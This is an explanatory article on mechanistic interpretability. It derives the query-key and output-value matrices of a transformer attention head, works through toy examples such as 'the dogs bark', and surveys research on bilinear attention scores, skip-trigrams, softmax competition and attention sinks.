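# Query-key and output-value circuits: how an attention head splits into where it looks and what it moves

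## What an attention head computes

An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information from one position in a text to another. The transformer is the neural-network design behind today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Many later language models keep only the half of the original design that works through a text from left to right and predicts what comes next. Each attention layer of such a model has several heads side by side (eight in the original), and each head has four matrices of learned numbers, called query, key, value and output.

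The four matrices work in pairs. The query and key matrices determine how strongly one position draws on another, and the value and output matrices determine what passes between them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named these pairs the QK circuit and the OV circuit and wrote each as a single matrix. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the detailed computations inside a trained network. Elhage and colleagues say that most of their mathematical observations "aren't in themselves novel", and they credit Dong and colleagues with deriving a central piece of the algebra earlier. They see their own contribution as using the algebra to interpret models.

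### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are mostly pieces of words. The MIT course notes *Transformers* (2024) give the example of "talked", which may split into "talk" and "ed". The vocabulary is fixed, with about 50,000 tokens in the models Elhage and colleagues studied. Each token has its own column of d_model learned numbers in the embedding matrix, W_E. The original transformer had a d_model of 512, and in large models it can reach the tens of thousands. If t is a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the token's index and zeros elsewhere, W_E t is that token's column.

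This column is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers, which carry information between positions, alternate with MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, small two-layer networks), which transform the vector at each position separately. Since layers only add, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have written. A layer can erase something only by writing its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. Some models encode word order by adding a position vector to the embedding at the start, while others bring position in only when a head compares queries with keys, as rotary encoding does.

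The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Information is stored in directions and subspaces. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than the components writing to it could fill. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to the same vector.

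After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Raising one token's logit makes that token more likely if the other logits stay the same.

The name "unembedding" is slightly misleading, because W_U helps predict the next token rather than undo W_E. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, whose logits are W_U W_E t. The best it can do is approximate how often each token follows the current one, so "Barack" gives "Obama", whereas an exact inverse would give "Barack" again. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note that models commonly reuse the transpose of W_E as W_U. This reuse makes W_U look like a way of undoing W_E.

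### One head, step by step

Jurafsky and Martin use the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where the last word may yet turn out to mean the chicken or the road. Take "it" as the destination token, the position that attends, with residual vector x_dest. Any position it may attend to is a source token, with residual vector x_source. The head begins with three multiplications:

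q = W_Q x_dest

k = W_K x_source

v = W_V x_source

These are the query, key and value vectors. Each has size d_head, which was 64 in the original transformer, so each matrix maps 512 numbers to 64. The head computes all three at every position, because each position is both a destination and a source for itself and every later position.

Next comes the attention score for the pair. The head takes the dot product of query and key (multiply matching coordinates, add up the results) and divides by the square root of d_head:

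score = q · k / sqrt(d_head)

The division keeps the scores from getting too large. If the coordinates of q and k were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d_head, as Vaswani and colleagues explain in a footnote. With 64 coordinates, the scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and dividing by 8 would bring it back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the softmax's gradients almost vanish, which would hinder training.

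The head then applies the causal mask, which sets the score of every position after the destination to minus infinity. Without the mask, the model would have access to the next word during training, when the whole text is present at once, and predicting it would be easy.

Softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero. Suppose, with invented numbers and one token per word, that "chicken" and "road" each score 3 and the other six words, including "it", score 0. Then "chicken" and "road" each get a weight of about 0.435, and the others get about 0.02 each. These weights are the attention pattern. Adding 10 to all eight scores would not change the weights, because only the differences between scores matter. The weights must sum to one, so a head always has to attend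 to something. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads sometimes put their weight on a default token when no source matches, and that this token's value vector is small, so the head moves little information.

The head now adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, to get a result vector r:

r = sum over sources of (weight × v)

In the example, r is mostly an equal blend of the values from "chicken" and "road", and it has only d_head numbers. The output matrix W_O, of size d_model by d_head, maps r to a vector of d_model numbers, the size of the residual stream. The head adds this vector, W_O r, to the residual vector at "it", so later layers can read some information about both nouns from that position.

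### Adding heads together

Vaswani and colleagues describe the last step differently. In their account the layer stacks the result vectors of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix, which makes it look as though the heads mix. Elhage and colleagues show that they don't. Cut the large matrix into blocks of d_head columns, one block per head, and the product falls apart into a sum (superscripts number the heads):

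W_O^all stack(r^1, r^2, …, r^H) = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + … + W_O^H r^H

For example, suppose there are two heads with d_head = 1, a stream of size 2, and a large matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). If the heads produce the results 5 and 6, multiplying the matrix by the stacked vector (5, 6) gives (17, 39). Separately, the first head writes 5 times the first column, (5, 15), and the second writes 6 times the second column, (12, 24), which also add up to (17, 39). Engineers prefer the stacked version because one big multiplication runs faster.

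So each head's contribution is a vector that one can compute, inspect or subtract separately from those of the other heads in its layer. But two heads may do the same job, and then one can appear unimportant because the other has the same effect. Heads in later layers also use the output of earlier heads, and some can't work without it.

The induction head is the best-known case. In a sequence A B … A, it attends from the second A to B, the token that followed the first A, and raises the logit for B as the next token. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the next position, so that the key at B matches the query from the second A.

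*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tests for induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports a second type that copies whole words, including words that span several tokens. Below, "induction head" means the token-level type.

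### Three simplifications

The algebra of heads is cleaner than a real transformer, in three places.

Many models add constant vectors, called biases, when they compute queries, keys and values. One can fold these biases into the weight matrices by giving the residual stream an extra coordinate that always equals 1. Multiplying the weight matrices without this coordinate leaves out the effects of the biases, such as a query bias that raises the attention scores of certain source tokens whatever the destination token.

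Layer normalization is harder to handle. In GPT-2, a layer that reads the stream first subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Many newer models use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. Everything except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, so it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The divisor changes from vector to vector, and researchers usually treat it as a given scale factor. This is harmless for a text the model has already processed, since the factor can be recorded. It causes errors when estimating what would have happened without a certain head, because removing the head's output also changes the divisor. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need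 LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. Estimates of heads' direct effects on the correct token's logit that held the factor fixed were off by 49% of the average true effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

That is a large error for a step often treated as a technicality. The same team also avoided it by replacing the layer normalizations in GPT-2 with fixed scalings, one at a time, and fine-tuning the model after each replacement. On text filtered to resemble the fine-tuning data, the resulting models had a prediction loss only 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparison model. In the small model, the error in the head estimates fell to zero.

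The third simplification is to leave out the MLP layers. They are nonlinear, so one can't multiply through them as one can through attention. This omits two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and in effect more, because many heads interact with MLP layers.

### Four terms from linear algebra

The query and key matrices affect the attention score only through their product, just as the value and output matrices affect what the head writes only through theirs. Both products are d_model by d_model matrices, and four concepts are enough to describe them.

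The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) sends every vector (a, b) to (a + 2b) times (1, 2). All its outputs lie on one line, so its rank is 1, although it has four nonzero entries. A head's two products also have low rank, at most d_head, because each passes its input through only d_head numbers.

If a matrix maps a nonzero vector to a multiple of itself, the multiplier is an eigenvalue of the matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) maps (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (1, −1) to (−1, 1), so its eigenvalues are 3 and −1. The output points in the same direction as the input when the eigenvalue is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative. Some matrices, such as the 90-degree rotation with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), turn every vector off its original line, and their eigenvalues are complex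 numbers.

Singular values also measure stretching, but they allow the output to point in a different direction from the input. Any matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, and the singular values are the stretch factors. The matrix with rows (0, 3) and (0, 0) sends (0, 1) to (3, 0) and (1, 0) to zero, so its singular values are 3 and 0, while both its eigenvalues are 0. This matters for heads because a head can read one direction strongly and write a quite different one, and you may not be able to detect this from the eigenvalues. The number of nonzero singular values equals the rank.

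A bilinear form takes two vectors and returns a number, u^T M v, that is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. If M has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), the form multiplies the first coordinate of u by the second coordinate of v. For u = (2, 0) and v = (0, 5) it gives 10, but with the vectors swapped it gives 0. Attention scores can be asymmetric in the same way, so a large score for "it" attending to "chicken" implies nothing about the score with the two residual vectors swapped.

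## Deriving the query-key form and the output-value map

An attention head uses queries and keys only to compute their dot product, so we can write the attention score as a function of the two residual vectors alone.

### The query-key matrix

Write the dot product as q^T k and substitute the definitions of q and k:

q^T k = (W_Q x_dest)^T (W_K x_source)

q^T k = x_dest^T W_Q^T W_K x_source

The second line follows because transposing a product reverses the order of its factors. The two weight matrices now stand side by side, and their product is the QK matrix, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. With the usual scaling, the score is

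score = x_dest^T W_QK x_source / sqrt(d_head)

In coordinates, the numerator is a sum over all pairs (i, j). Each term is the product of coordinate i of the destination vector, the entry of W_QK in row i and column j, and coordinate j of the source vector. So the rows of W_QK correspond to destination coordinates and the columns to source coordinates. For example, an entry of 4 in row 1, column 2 adds 4 to the numerator when the destination has a 1 in its first coordinate and the source has a 1 in its second.

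Other authors write the same matrix differently. Elhage and colleagues leave out the division by sqrt(d_head), a constant that can be folded into W_Q. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) treat residual vectors as rows and so write W_Q W_K^T. In *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, O'Desky (2026) puts the source first, which gives the transpose, W_K^T W_Q. The transpose swaps the roles of rows and columns, so interpreting a published plot correctly requires knowing which convention it uses.

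### The output-value matrix

On the output side, write A_ij for the weight that destination i gives source j in the attention pattern. The head's output at position i is

h(x)_i = W_O (sum over j of A_ij W_V x_j)

h(x)_i = sum over j of A_ij W_O W_V x_j

W_O can move inside the sum because matrix multiplication is linear and the weights A_ij are scalars. The product W_O W_V is the OV matrix, W_OV. It maps the residual vector at a source position to the vector the head would write if its attention weight on that position were 1.

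The formula covers one destination at a time. To cover all of them, put the residual vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X, with one row per coordinate and one column per position. Multiplying X from the left by W_OV changes each column separately and mixes nothing between positions. Multiplying from the right by A^T blends whole columns and leaves the coordinates within each column in place. The head does both:

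h(X) = W_OV X A^T

Elhage and colleagues write this as h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x. The symbol ⊗ denotes the tensor product, which here pairs a matrix acting on positions with a matrix acting on vectors. The three steps of the usual description each act on one side only and have the identity matrix, Id, on the other:

(Id ⊗ W_O) (A ⊗ Id) (Id ⊗ W_V) x

Tensor products multiply factor by factor. The position factors give Id × A × Id = A, and the vector factors give W_O × Id × W_V = W_OV. The LessWrong post *understanding the tensor product formulation in transformer* works through the same identity in indices, with residual vectors as rows, and concludes that any product of three matrices can be rewritten this way. So the notation adds no assumption about transformers and only shows that the order of the steps doesn't matter. A head could apply W_OV to every source vector and then blend the results,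 or blend the source vectors and then apply W_OV once, and the output would be the same.

A ⊗ W_OV can also be written as an ordinary matrix that acts on the residual vectors of all tokens stacked into one long vector. For a three-token text, this matrix has nine blocks, and the block for destination i and source j is W_OV scaled by A_ij.

The whole map is linear in x if A is fixed. But the head computes A from x, through the scores and the softmax, so the head is not linear.

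### "The dogs bark"

Take a residual stream with only three coordinates, (verb, noun, plural), and the text "the dogs bark", one token per word. Let "the" have the vector (0, 0, 0), "dogs" (0, 1, 1) and "bark" (1, 0, 0). The head is meant to tell a verb whether its subject is plural. It has d_head = 1, so queries, keys and values are single numbers and the scaling factor is 1. Its weights are

W_Q = (4, 0, 0), W_K = (0, 1, 0), W_V = (0, 0, 1)

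and W_O is the column with entries 0, 0 and 1. In words, verbs produce a query of 4, nouns produce a key of 1, and the value and output matrices read and write "plural".

With "bark" as the destination, the query is 4, and the sources give these numbers:

| Source token | Key | Score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| dogs | 1 | 4 | 0.96 | 1 |
| bark | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

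The weight for "dogs" is e^4 / (e^4 + 1 + 1), or about 0.96. The head writes (0, 0, 0.96), and the vector at "bark" becomes (1, 0, 0.96). A later layer that predicts the next word can now use the fact that the subject is plural.

The two products give the same result without queries, keys or values. W_QK is the column (4, 0, 0) times the row (0, 1, 0), which has the rows

(0, 4, 0)

(0, 0, 0)

(0, 0, 0)

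Its one nonzero entry stands in the "verb" row and the "noun" column: a verb attends to a noun. W_OV has the rows

(0, 0, 0)

(0, 0, 0)

(0, 0, 1)

so it keeps "plural" and discards everything else about the source. The noun coordinate attracts the attention, and the head doesn't copy it.

Of the other two positions, "the" can attend only to itself, and the head writes nothing there. "Dogs" has no verb coordinate, so its query is 0 and its scores for "the" and for itself are both 0. Softmax therefore gives each a weight of 0.5, and the head writes 0.5 of "plural" back onto "dogs". A default token with a small value vector would reduce this side effect.

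### A bilinear form, not a similarity

Many introductions fairly describe attention as a search for keys that resemble the query, but the residual vectors behind a high-scoring query and key need not resemble each other. In the example, the residual vectors for "bark" and "dogs" have a dot product of 0, yet the pair gets the highest score in the text. The vector for "dogs" has a dot product of 2 with itself, but the score of "dogs" with itself is 0.

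The score is a bilinear form with matrix W_QK, and the ordinary dot product is the special case in which that matrix is the identity. The dot product is usable as a measure of similarity because swapping the vectors doesn't change it and every nonzero vector has a positive product with itself. The score need not have either property for a general W_QK.

Any square matrix splits uniquely into a symmetric part, (W_QK + W_QK^T)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (W_QK − W_QK^T)/2. The symmetric part contributes the average of the two scores a pair would get in either order, and the antisymmetric part contributes half their difference. "Bark" attending to "dogs" scores 4, and "dogs" attending to "bark" would score 0 without the causal mask. The symmetric part contributes 2 in both directions, and the antisymmetric part contributes 2 when "bark" attends to "dogs" and −2 in the reverse direction.

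In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) deleted either the symmetric or the antisymmetric part from one head of GPT-2 Small at a time. Summed over all 144 heads, deleting the symmetric part raised the prediction loss by 2.60, while deleting the antisymmetric part raised it by 0.39. So most heads hardly use the antisymmetric part on ordinary text. A few heads rely on it more in a task that requires induction. Deleting it from one induction head, head 1 in layer 5, raised the loss on that task from 0.21 to 1.77. Deleting it from a head that attends to the previous token raised the loss by about 50%.

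Li also found that heads that attend to the previous token tend to have a larger antisymmetric share (a rank correlation of 0.47), and heads that attend to earlier copies of the same token tend to have a smaller one (−0.59). This is plausible, since "is the same token as" holds in both directions and "comes just before" doesn't. Li had also predicted that induction heads would be strongly antisymmetric, but they leaned towards symmetry. The size of a head's antisymmetric part is a poor guide to whether the head needs it, since none of the summary numbers Li tried could predict which heads would perform worse without it.

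Training also affects how symmetric W_QK is. In the analysis by Saponati and colleagues, each time the model uses token j to predict token i, training adds a multiple of x_i x_j^T to W_QK. A model that learns to fill in gaps uses each token in a pair to predict the other, so training adds both x_i x_j^T and x_j x_i^T, and the sum drifts towards symmetry. A model that predicts from left to right only uses the earlier token to predict the later one. Across many published models, those trained to fill in gaps did have more symmetric QK matrices. But O'Desky found that in each of 14 left-to-right models, between 76% and 99% of heads had a larger symmetric share than a random matrix would have on average. The gap-filling argument doesn't explain this, and O'Desky lists it as an open question.

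The other property, a positive score of every vector with itself, also fails. If a head has independent query and key matrices, and d_head is at most half of d_model, one can almost always find a residual vector whose key is the negative of its query. Its score with itself is then minus the squared length of the query. O'Desky proves the sharper result that, for such a head, the symmetric part of W_QK has exactly d_head positive and d_head negative eigenvalues. For the toy head, these are 2 and −2. All 9,512 heads in the 14 models fit this rule, but the fit has nothing to do with language, since almost any randomly chosen pair of matrices would fit it too. A head could be a true similarity if W_Q and W_K were equal, but the standard design doesn't make them equal. The matrix is therefore only loosely "an alternative metric" on the embedding space, as Saponati and colleagues call it.

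The score also isn't a negative distance. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) gives a short proof for scores of the form −(q − k)^T M (q − k), where M is a nonzero symmetric matrix. When q is zero, a bilinear score is zero for every key, but the distance score is −k^T M k, which is nonzero for some k. With an ordinary distance, moving a key further out past the query lowers the score. Because a bilinear score lacks the k^T M k term, doubling the key doubles the score, so a long key that points in roughly the right direction can score higher than a shorter one that matches the query exactly.

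### A head that attends to the odd one out

A QK matrix can also give higher scores to tokens that don't belong together than to tokens that do. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for browsing what attention heads do across large amounts of text, describes such a head in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. The head links mismatched tokens, mostly places but also some people and sports teams. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", although Kidd is best known as a Net. In sentences written to test the head, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

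Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that list five cities and say they are all in a certain country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own.

To see where this comes from, they computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city, in short neutral sentences, and subtracted the average query and the average key. They compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a mean cosine of +0.17. Between the country's query and the keys of its own cities the mean is −0.47. For cities in other countries it is +0.01. So W_Q and W_K between them take vectors that are mildly alike and make them clearly opposed. (W_QK alone determines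 the sign of each of these products. The size of the cosine also depends on the coordinates that the head happens to use for queries and keys.)

The near-zero figure for foreign cities suggests that the head doesn't need any representation of "doesn't belong". It lowers the scores of the cities that do belong, and because attention weights must sum to one, the other tokens get more weight. In an invented example where four French cities score −3 each and a Kenyan one scores 0, softmax over the five gives the Kenyan city 0.83 and each French city about 0.04. Luger and colleagues call this behaviour same-set suppression. "Suppression" here refers to lowering attention scores, and the head may or may not also lower the logit of the token it attends to.

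On ordinary text the pattern is much less clean, and Luger and colleagues regard the head as only partially understood. Some of the passages that activate it have nothing to do with places, and in others it attends between places in the same region. They were able to explain one puzzling case. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08. When they substituted each of 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambia-related features (directions in the residual stream that stand for interpretable properties) at "a". The later head responded to these features rather than to the word itself.

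### Expanding to the vocabulary

W_QK and W_OV act on residual vectors, whose coordinates have no meaning of their own. In the first layer one can get around this, because there each residual vector is just the embedding W_E t of a known token (leaving position aside). Substituting it for both vectors gives the numerator of the score as

t_dest^T (W_E^T W_QK W_E) t_source

The matrix in brackets is the expanded QK matrix, with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Following the head's output directly to the logits gives the expanded OV matrix, W_U W_OV W_E. Layer normalization is easy to handle in the first attention layer because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one can apply it to every column of W_E in advance.

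In the expanded QK matrix, each row corresponds to a destination token and each column to a source token, and each entry is the attention score for that pair. The diagonal holds each token's score for attending to an earlier copy of itself. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because adding a constant to a whole row leaves the attention pattern unchanged.

In the expanded OV matrix, each column corresponds to an attended source token and shows how much full attention to that token would raise or lower each logit. Each row corresponds to a possible next token and shows which source tokens promote it. The diagonal holds each token's effect on its own logit, so large positive entries there suggest copying. Adding the same amount to every entry in a column shifts all the logits equally and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so an entry means little without comparison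 to the rest of its column.

In one example from Elhage and colleagues, "Israel" appears in the text and a later "K" is followed by "nes", on the way to "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. This example corresponds to two large matrix entries, one in the expanded QK matrix at the row for "K" and the column for "Israel", and the other in the expanded OV matrix at the row for "nes" and the column for "Israel".

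With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read. A LessWrong tutorial, *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example*, uses a model small enough to plot in full. Its vocabulary is the integers from 0 to 63, and its single head has learned to output the largest number in a short list. The plot of the expanded OV matrix shows a bright diagonal, which means the head predicts whichever number it attends to. The plot of the expanded QK matrix looks like noise because the formula leaves out the position vectors that this model adds to its embeddings. With those vectors added back for the last position and the one before it, the plot shows that larger numbers get higher scores from every destination.

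In deeper layers, the expanded matrices don't fully describe a head, because the residual vector also contains whatever earlier heads and MLP layers have written. These additions can strongly affect attention. In the Zambian passage, "Ivory" attends to "a", though nothing in the embedding of "a" would lead us to expect this.

### Why models keep the factors apart

Elhage and colleagues warn that running a model with the multiplied-out matrices "would be horribly inefficient". In the original transformer, d_model = 512 and d_head = 64, so W_Q and W_K together hold 65,536 numbers, while W_QK holds 262,144. Computing a query and a key for one position takes 65,536 multiplications, and each comparison between two positions takes another 64. With W_QK, these counts would rise to 262,144 per position and 512 per comparison. Using W_OV would be similarly inefficient, because the head would have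 to blend vectors of 512 numbers instead of 64. The expanded matrices are even larger, and at two bytes per entry, one of them would take up about 5 gigabytes for a single head.

Some recent models are a partial exception. They use multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by compressing each token's residual vector into a shorter latent vector and deriving the keys and values of all heads from it. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes how each head's query and key matrices can be merged into a single W_QK when such a model runs. This W_QK acts on latent vectors, so it is much smaller than one that acts on the residual stream. The value and output matrices can be merged in the same way, but according to *TPLA* (2025), a paper on running these models across several processors, engineers usually don't do this because the resulting matrix would be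 impractically large.

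## How far "where to look" and "what to move" can be studied apart

W_QK affects a head's output only through the attention pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the vectors W_OV x_j, so it is linear in the source vectors x_j, and W_OV is the only weight matrix it depends on. If two destination tokens give a source the same weight, the head writes the same vector from that source to both. In this sense, Elhage and colleagues describe where a head looks and what it moves as completely separable.

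"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" supports studying where a head looks separately from what it moves with a thought experiment in which a model runs twice. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second uses those patterns instead of computing new ones. In an attention-only model without layer normalization, the second run's logits are a linear function of the tokens. If the model has one layer, the recorded patterns depend only on the QK matrices and the embeddings. In deeper models they also depend on the OV matrices of earlier heads, because those heads write to the vectors that later heads compare.

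### What fixed patterns leave unexplained

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves out why the heads attended where they did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, show how this limits attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features in a model influence each other and its output. In one example, a short prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off just after a second "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". With fixed patterns, the graph correctly showed a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it didn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word. The researchers say this omission made the graphs useless for many prompts.

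In some cases the answer depends mainly on where heads attend. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to confirm that a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question says red. In both cases the graph led back to fairly generic noun features on the word "banana", which varied somewhat between the prompts but not in a way that explained the different answers. The important difference was which heads attended. One group attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another when they clash. Kamath and colleagues found this by splitting the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. They then replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads only. The first group attended less, the second attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

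### "Keep in mind" and "keep at bay"

The separation also limits what one head can do. Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer models in terms of skip-trigrams, which consist of a source token, a later destination token, and the output token that comes next, as in "keep … in mind". A head's contribution to a skip-trigram is the attention weight, which depends on the source and the destination, multiplied by an entry of the expanded OV matrix, which depends on the source and the output. Neither factor depends on both the destination and the output.

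Suppose, with invented numbers, that full attention to "keep" adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 2 to the logit of "bay":

| Destination token | Weight on "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| at | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Both rows are multiples of (4, 2), so the table of effects has rank 1. Changing the attention weights can make a row larger or smaller, but it can't make the head favour "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". A head that raises "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A table that raised only the two correct phrases would have rows such as (3, 0) and (0, 3), and so would have rank 2.

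Elhage and colleagues often found such unwanted combinations in their one-layer models. They call them bugs, though the gains that come with them probably outweigh the harm. They didn't measure how much the bugs worsen the model's predictions. The rest of the model may hide some of the damage. For example, the direct path from embedding to logits can favour "mind" after every "in", whether or not "keep" has appeared.

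Two heads can produce the rank-2 table as the sum of their own tables. One attends to "keep" only from "in" and raises "mind", and the other attends to it only from "at" and raises "bay". This might suggest that a model needs another head for each further phrase with "keep", and an early experiment seemed to support that. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes small one-layer models trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than they would by chance. These shared a source token but had different outputs for different destinations. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads.

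Two months later the same team had found a cheaper solution. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), two heads are enough to handle a large number of these skip-trigrams without error. Applied to "keep", the method works like this:

- The first head always attends from the current token to itself. It raises "mind" at every "in" and "bay" at every "at", as if "keep" had occurred.
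- The second head attends to "keep" if it is in the text, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the first head's output.

The two heads cancel unless "keep" is present, in which case the first head's output remains. In trained models the roles are less cleanly divided, and each head handles some of the skip-trigrams. Neither head copies anything from "keep"; it affects the prediction only by drawing the second head's attention away from the current token. So the rank-1 limit applies to what a head moves directly from a source, not to the source's total influence, because a source can also change how much attention the other sources get.

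### A score counts only against its competitors

Individual entries of the expanded QK matrix are hard to interpret because the scores compete in the softmax. Adding the same number c to all the scores doesn't change the softmax output, because the factor e^c cancels.

It follows that part of W_QK can change without any effect on the head. The biases are the simplest case. With a query bias b_Q and a key bias b_K, the dot product of query and key is

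(W_Q x_dest + b_Q)^T (W_K x_source + b_K)

= x_dest^T W_QK x_source + b_Q^T W_K x_source + x_dest^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K

The last two terms don't contain x_source, so they are the same for every source and cancel in the softmax. The key bias appears only in these terms, so *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) calls it redundant. The query bias matters because b_Q^T W_K x_source differs between sources. If we fold the biases into W_QK through an extra coordinate that always equals 1, the row for that coordinate affects attention but the column doesn't. Any other source direction along which all the sources in a text have equal components also has no effect on attention, so a large entry in W_QK may do nothing.

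The size of the scores is a separate problem. For a given destination, the head compares every source with the same vector, W_QK^T x_dest. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) points out that making this vector longer multiplies all the scores by the same factor and concentrates the attention on the highest-scoring sources. A row of large entries in the expanded QK matrix can therefore mean that a destination token attends more selectively, but not that it attends more in total, since its weights always sum to one. Elhage and colleagues see no clearly right way to normalize scores across destinations.

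Comparing heads raises the same difficulty, because each has its own softmax. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the query and key matrices of a small language model into simple pieces and measured how strongly each pair of pieces interacts in each head. Before comparing heads, they subtracted each head's mean interaction strength and divided by its standard deviation. This puts the heads on a common scale but hides how selective each head is.

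Even within one row, the weight that a score produces depends on the rest of the text. If one of ten sources scores 3 and the others score 0, it gets a weight of 0.69. If one of the others scores 6 instead, the first source's weight falls to 0.05, although its own score hasn't changed. Similarly, suppose a head attends to "bank" and raises "loan". If "river" scores 5 more than "bank", it gets about 148 times the weight, and if the head also writes almost nothing from "river", the presence of "river" nearly removes the head's boost to "loan". The entries for "bank" in either matrix don't show this effect.

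Luger and colleagues note that a head can follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by scoring A higher than B. They don't know how common such rules are, because they studied only one pair of tokens at a time, which can't reveal logic that depends on competition. Kamath and colleagues have a related problem, because their method gives the positive and negative contributions to the score at every position, but they still have to find the important competitors by hand.

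### High attention, little movement

A high attention weight doesn't guarantee that a head moves much from a source. Source j contributes A_ij W_OV x_j to the output, so the length of its contribution is the weight times the length of W_OV x_j. A source with weight 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a source with weight 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed using this product instead of the weight alone. Elhage and colleagues plot a similar measure, the weight times the length of the value vector. The first measure is safer, because the length of a value vector also depends on the coordinates the head happens to use for values.

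The difference is largest at attention sinks, the default tokens that heads attend to when no source matches. The first token in a text is often one. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) compared the sink's value vector with a typical value vector in the same head. In five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families, the median ratio of the sink vector's length to the typical vector's length was between 0.05 and 0.30. The sink's vector also pointed slightly away from the others, with median cosines of about −0.1 to −0.2.

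*Contribution Weights* (2026) concludes from this opposition that a head's output is smallest when a little weight goes to tokens other than the sink, because their values partly cancel the sink's. The output may be only slightly smaller than when the sink gets all the attention. If the sink's vector has length 0.2, the blend of the others has length 1 and their cosine is −0.15, the output shrinks from 0.20 at full attention to 0.19 at its minimum. In such a case, treating the sink as an off switch is a good approximation.

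The share of attention a token receives isn't always a good guide to how much it contributes to a head's output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines models that process both images and text, where some image tokens also act as sinks. In models whose layers can attend to the whole input, these tokens took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image, but their contribution was only 3% to 16% as long as the head's full output. Gemma-4 has layers that attend only within a limited window and can't reach the sink in the text. In those layers, the image sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, and their contribution was 1.0 to 1.2 times as long as the full output. (The ratio can exceed 1 because other contributions may partly cancel it.) Removing them changed the output's direction substantially. You can't distinguish these two cases from an attention map alone.

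### Which half is harder to read?

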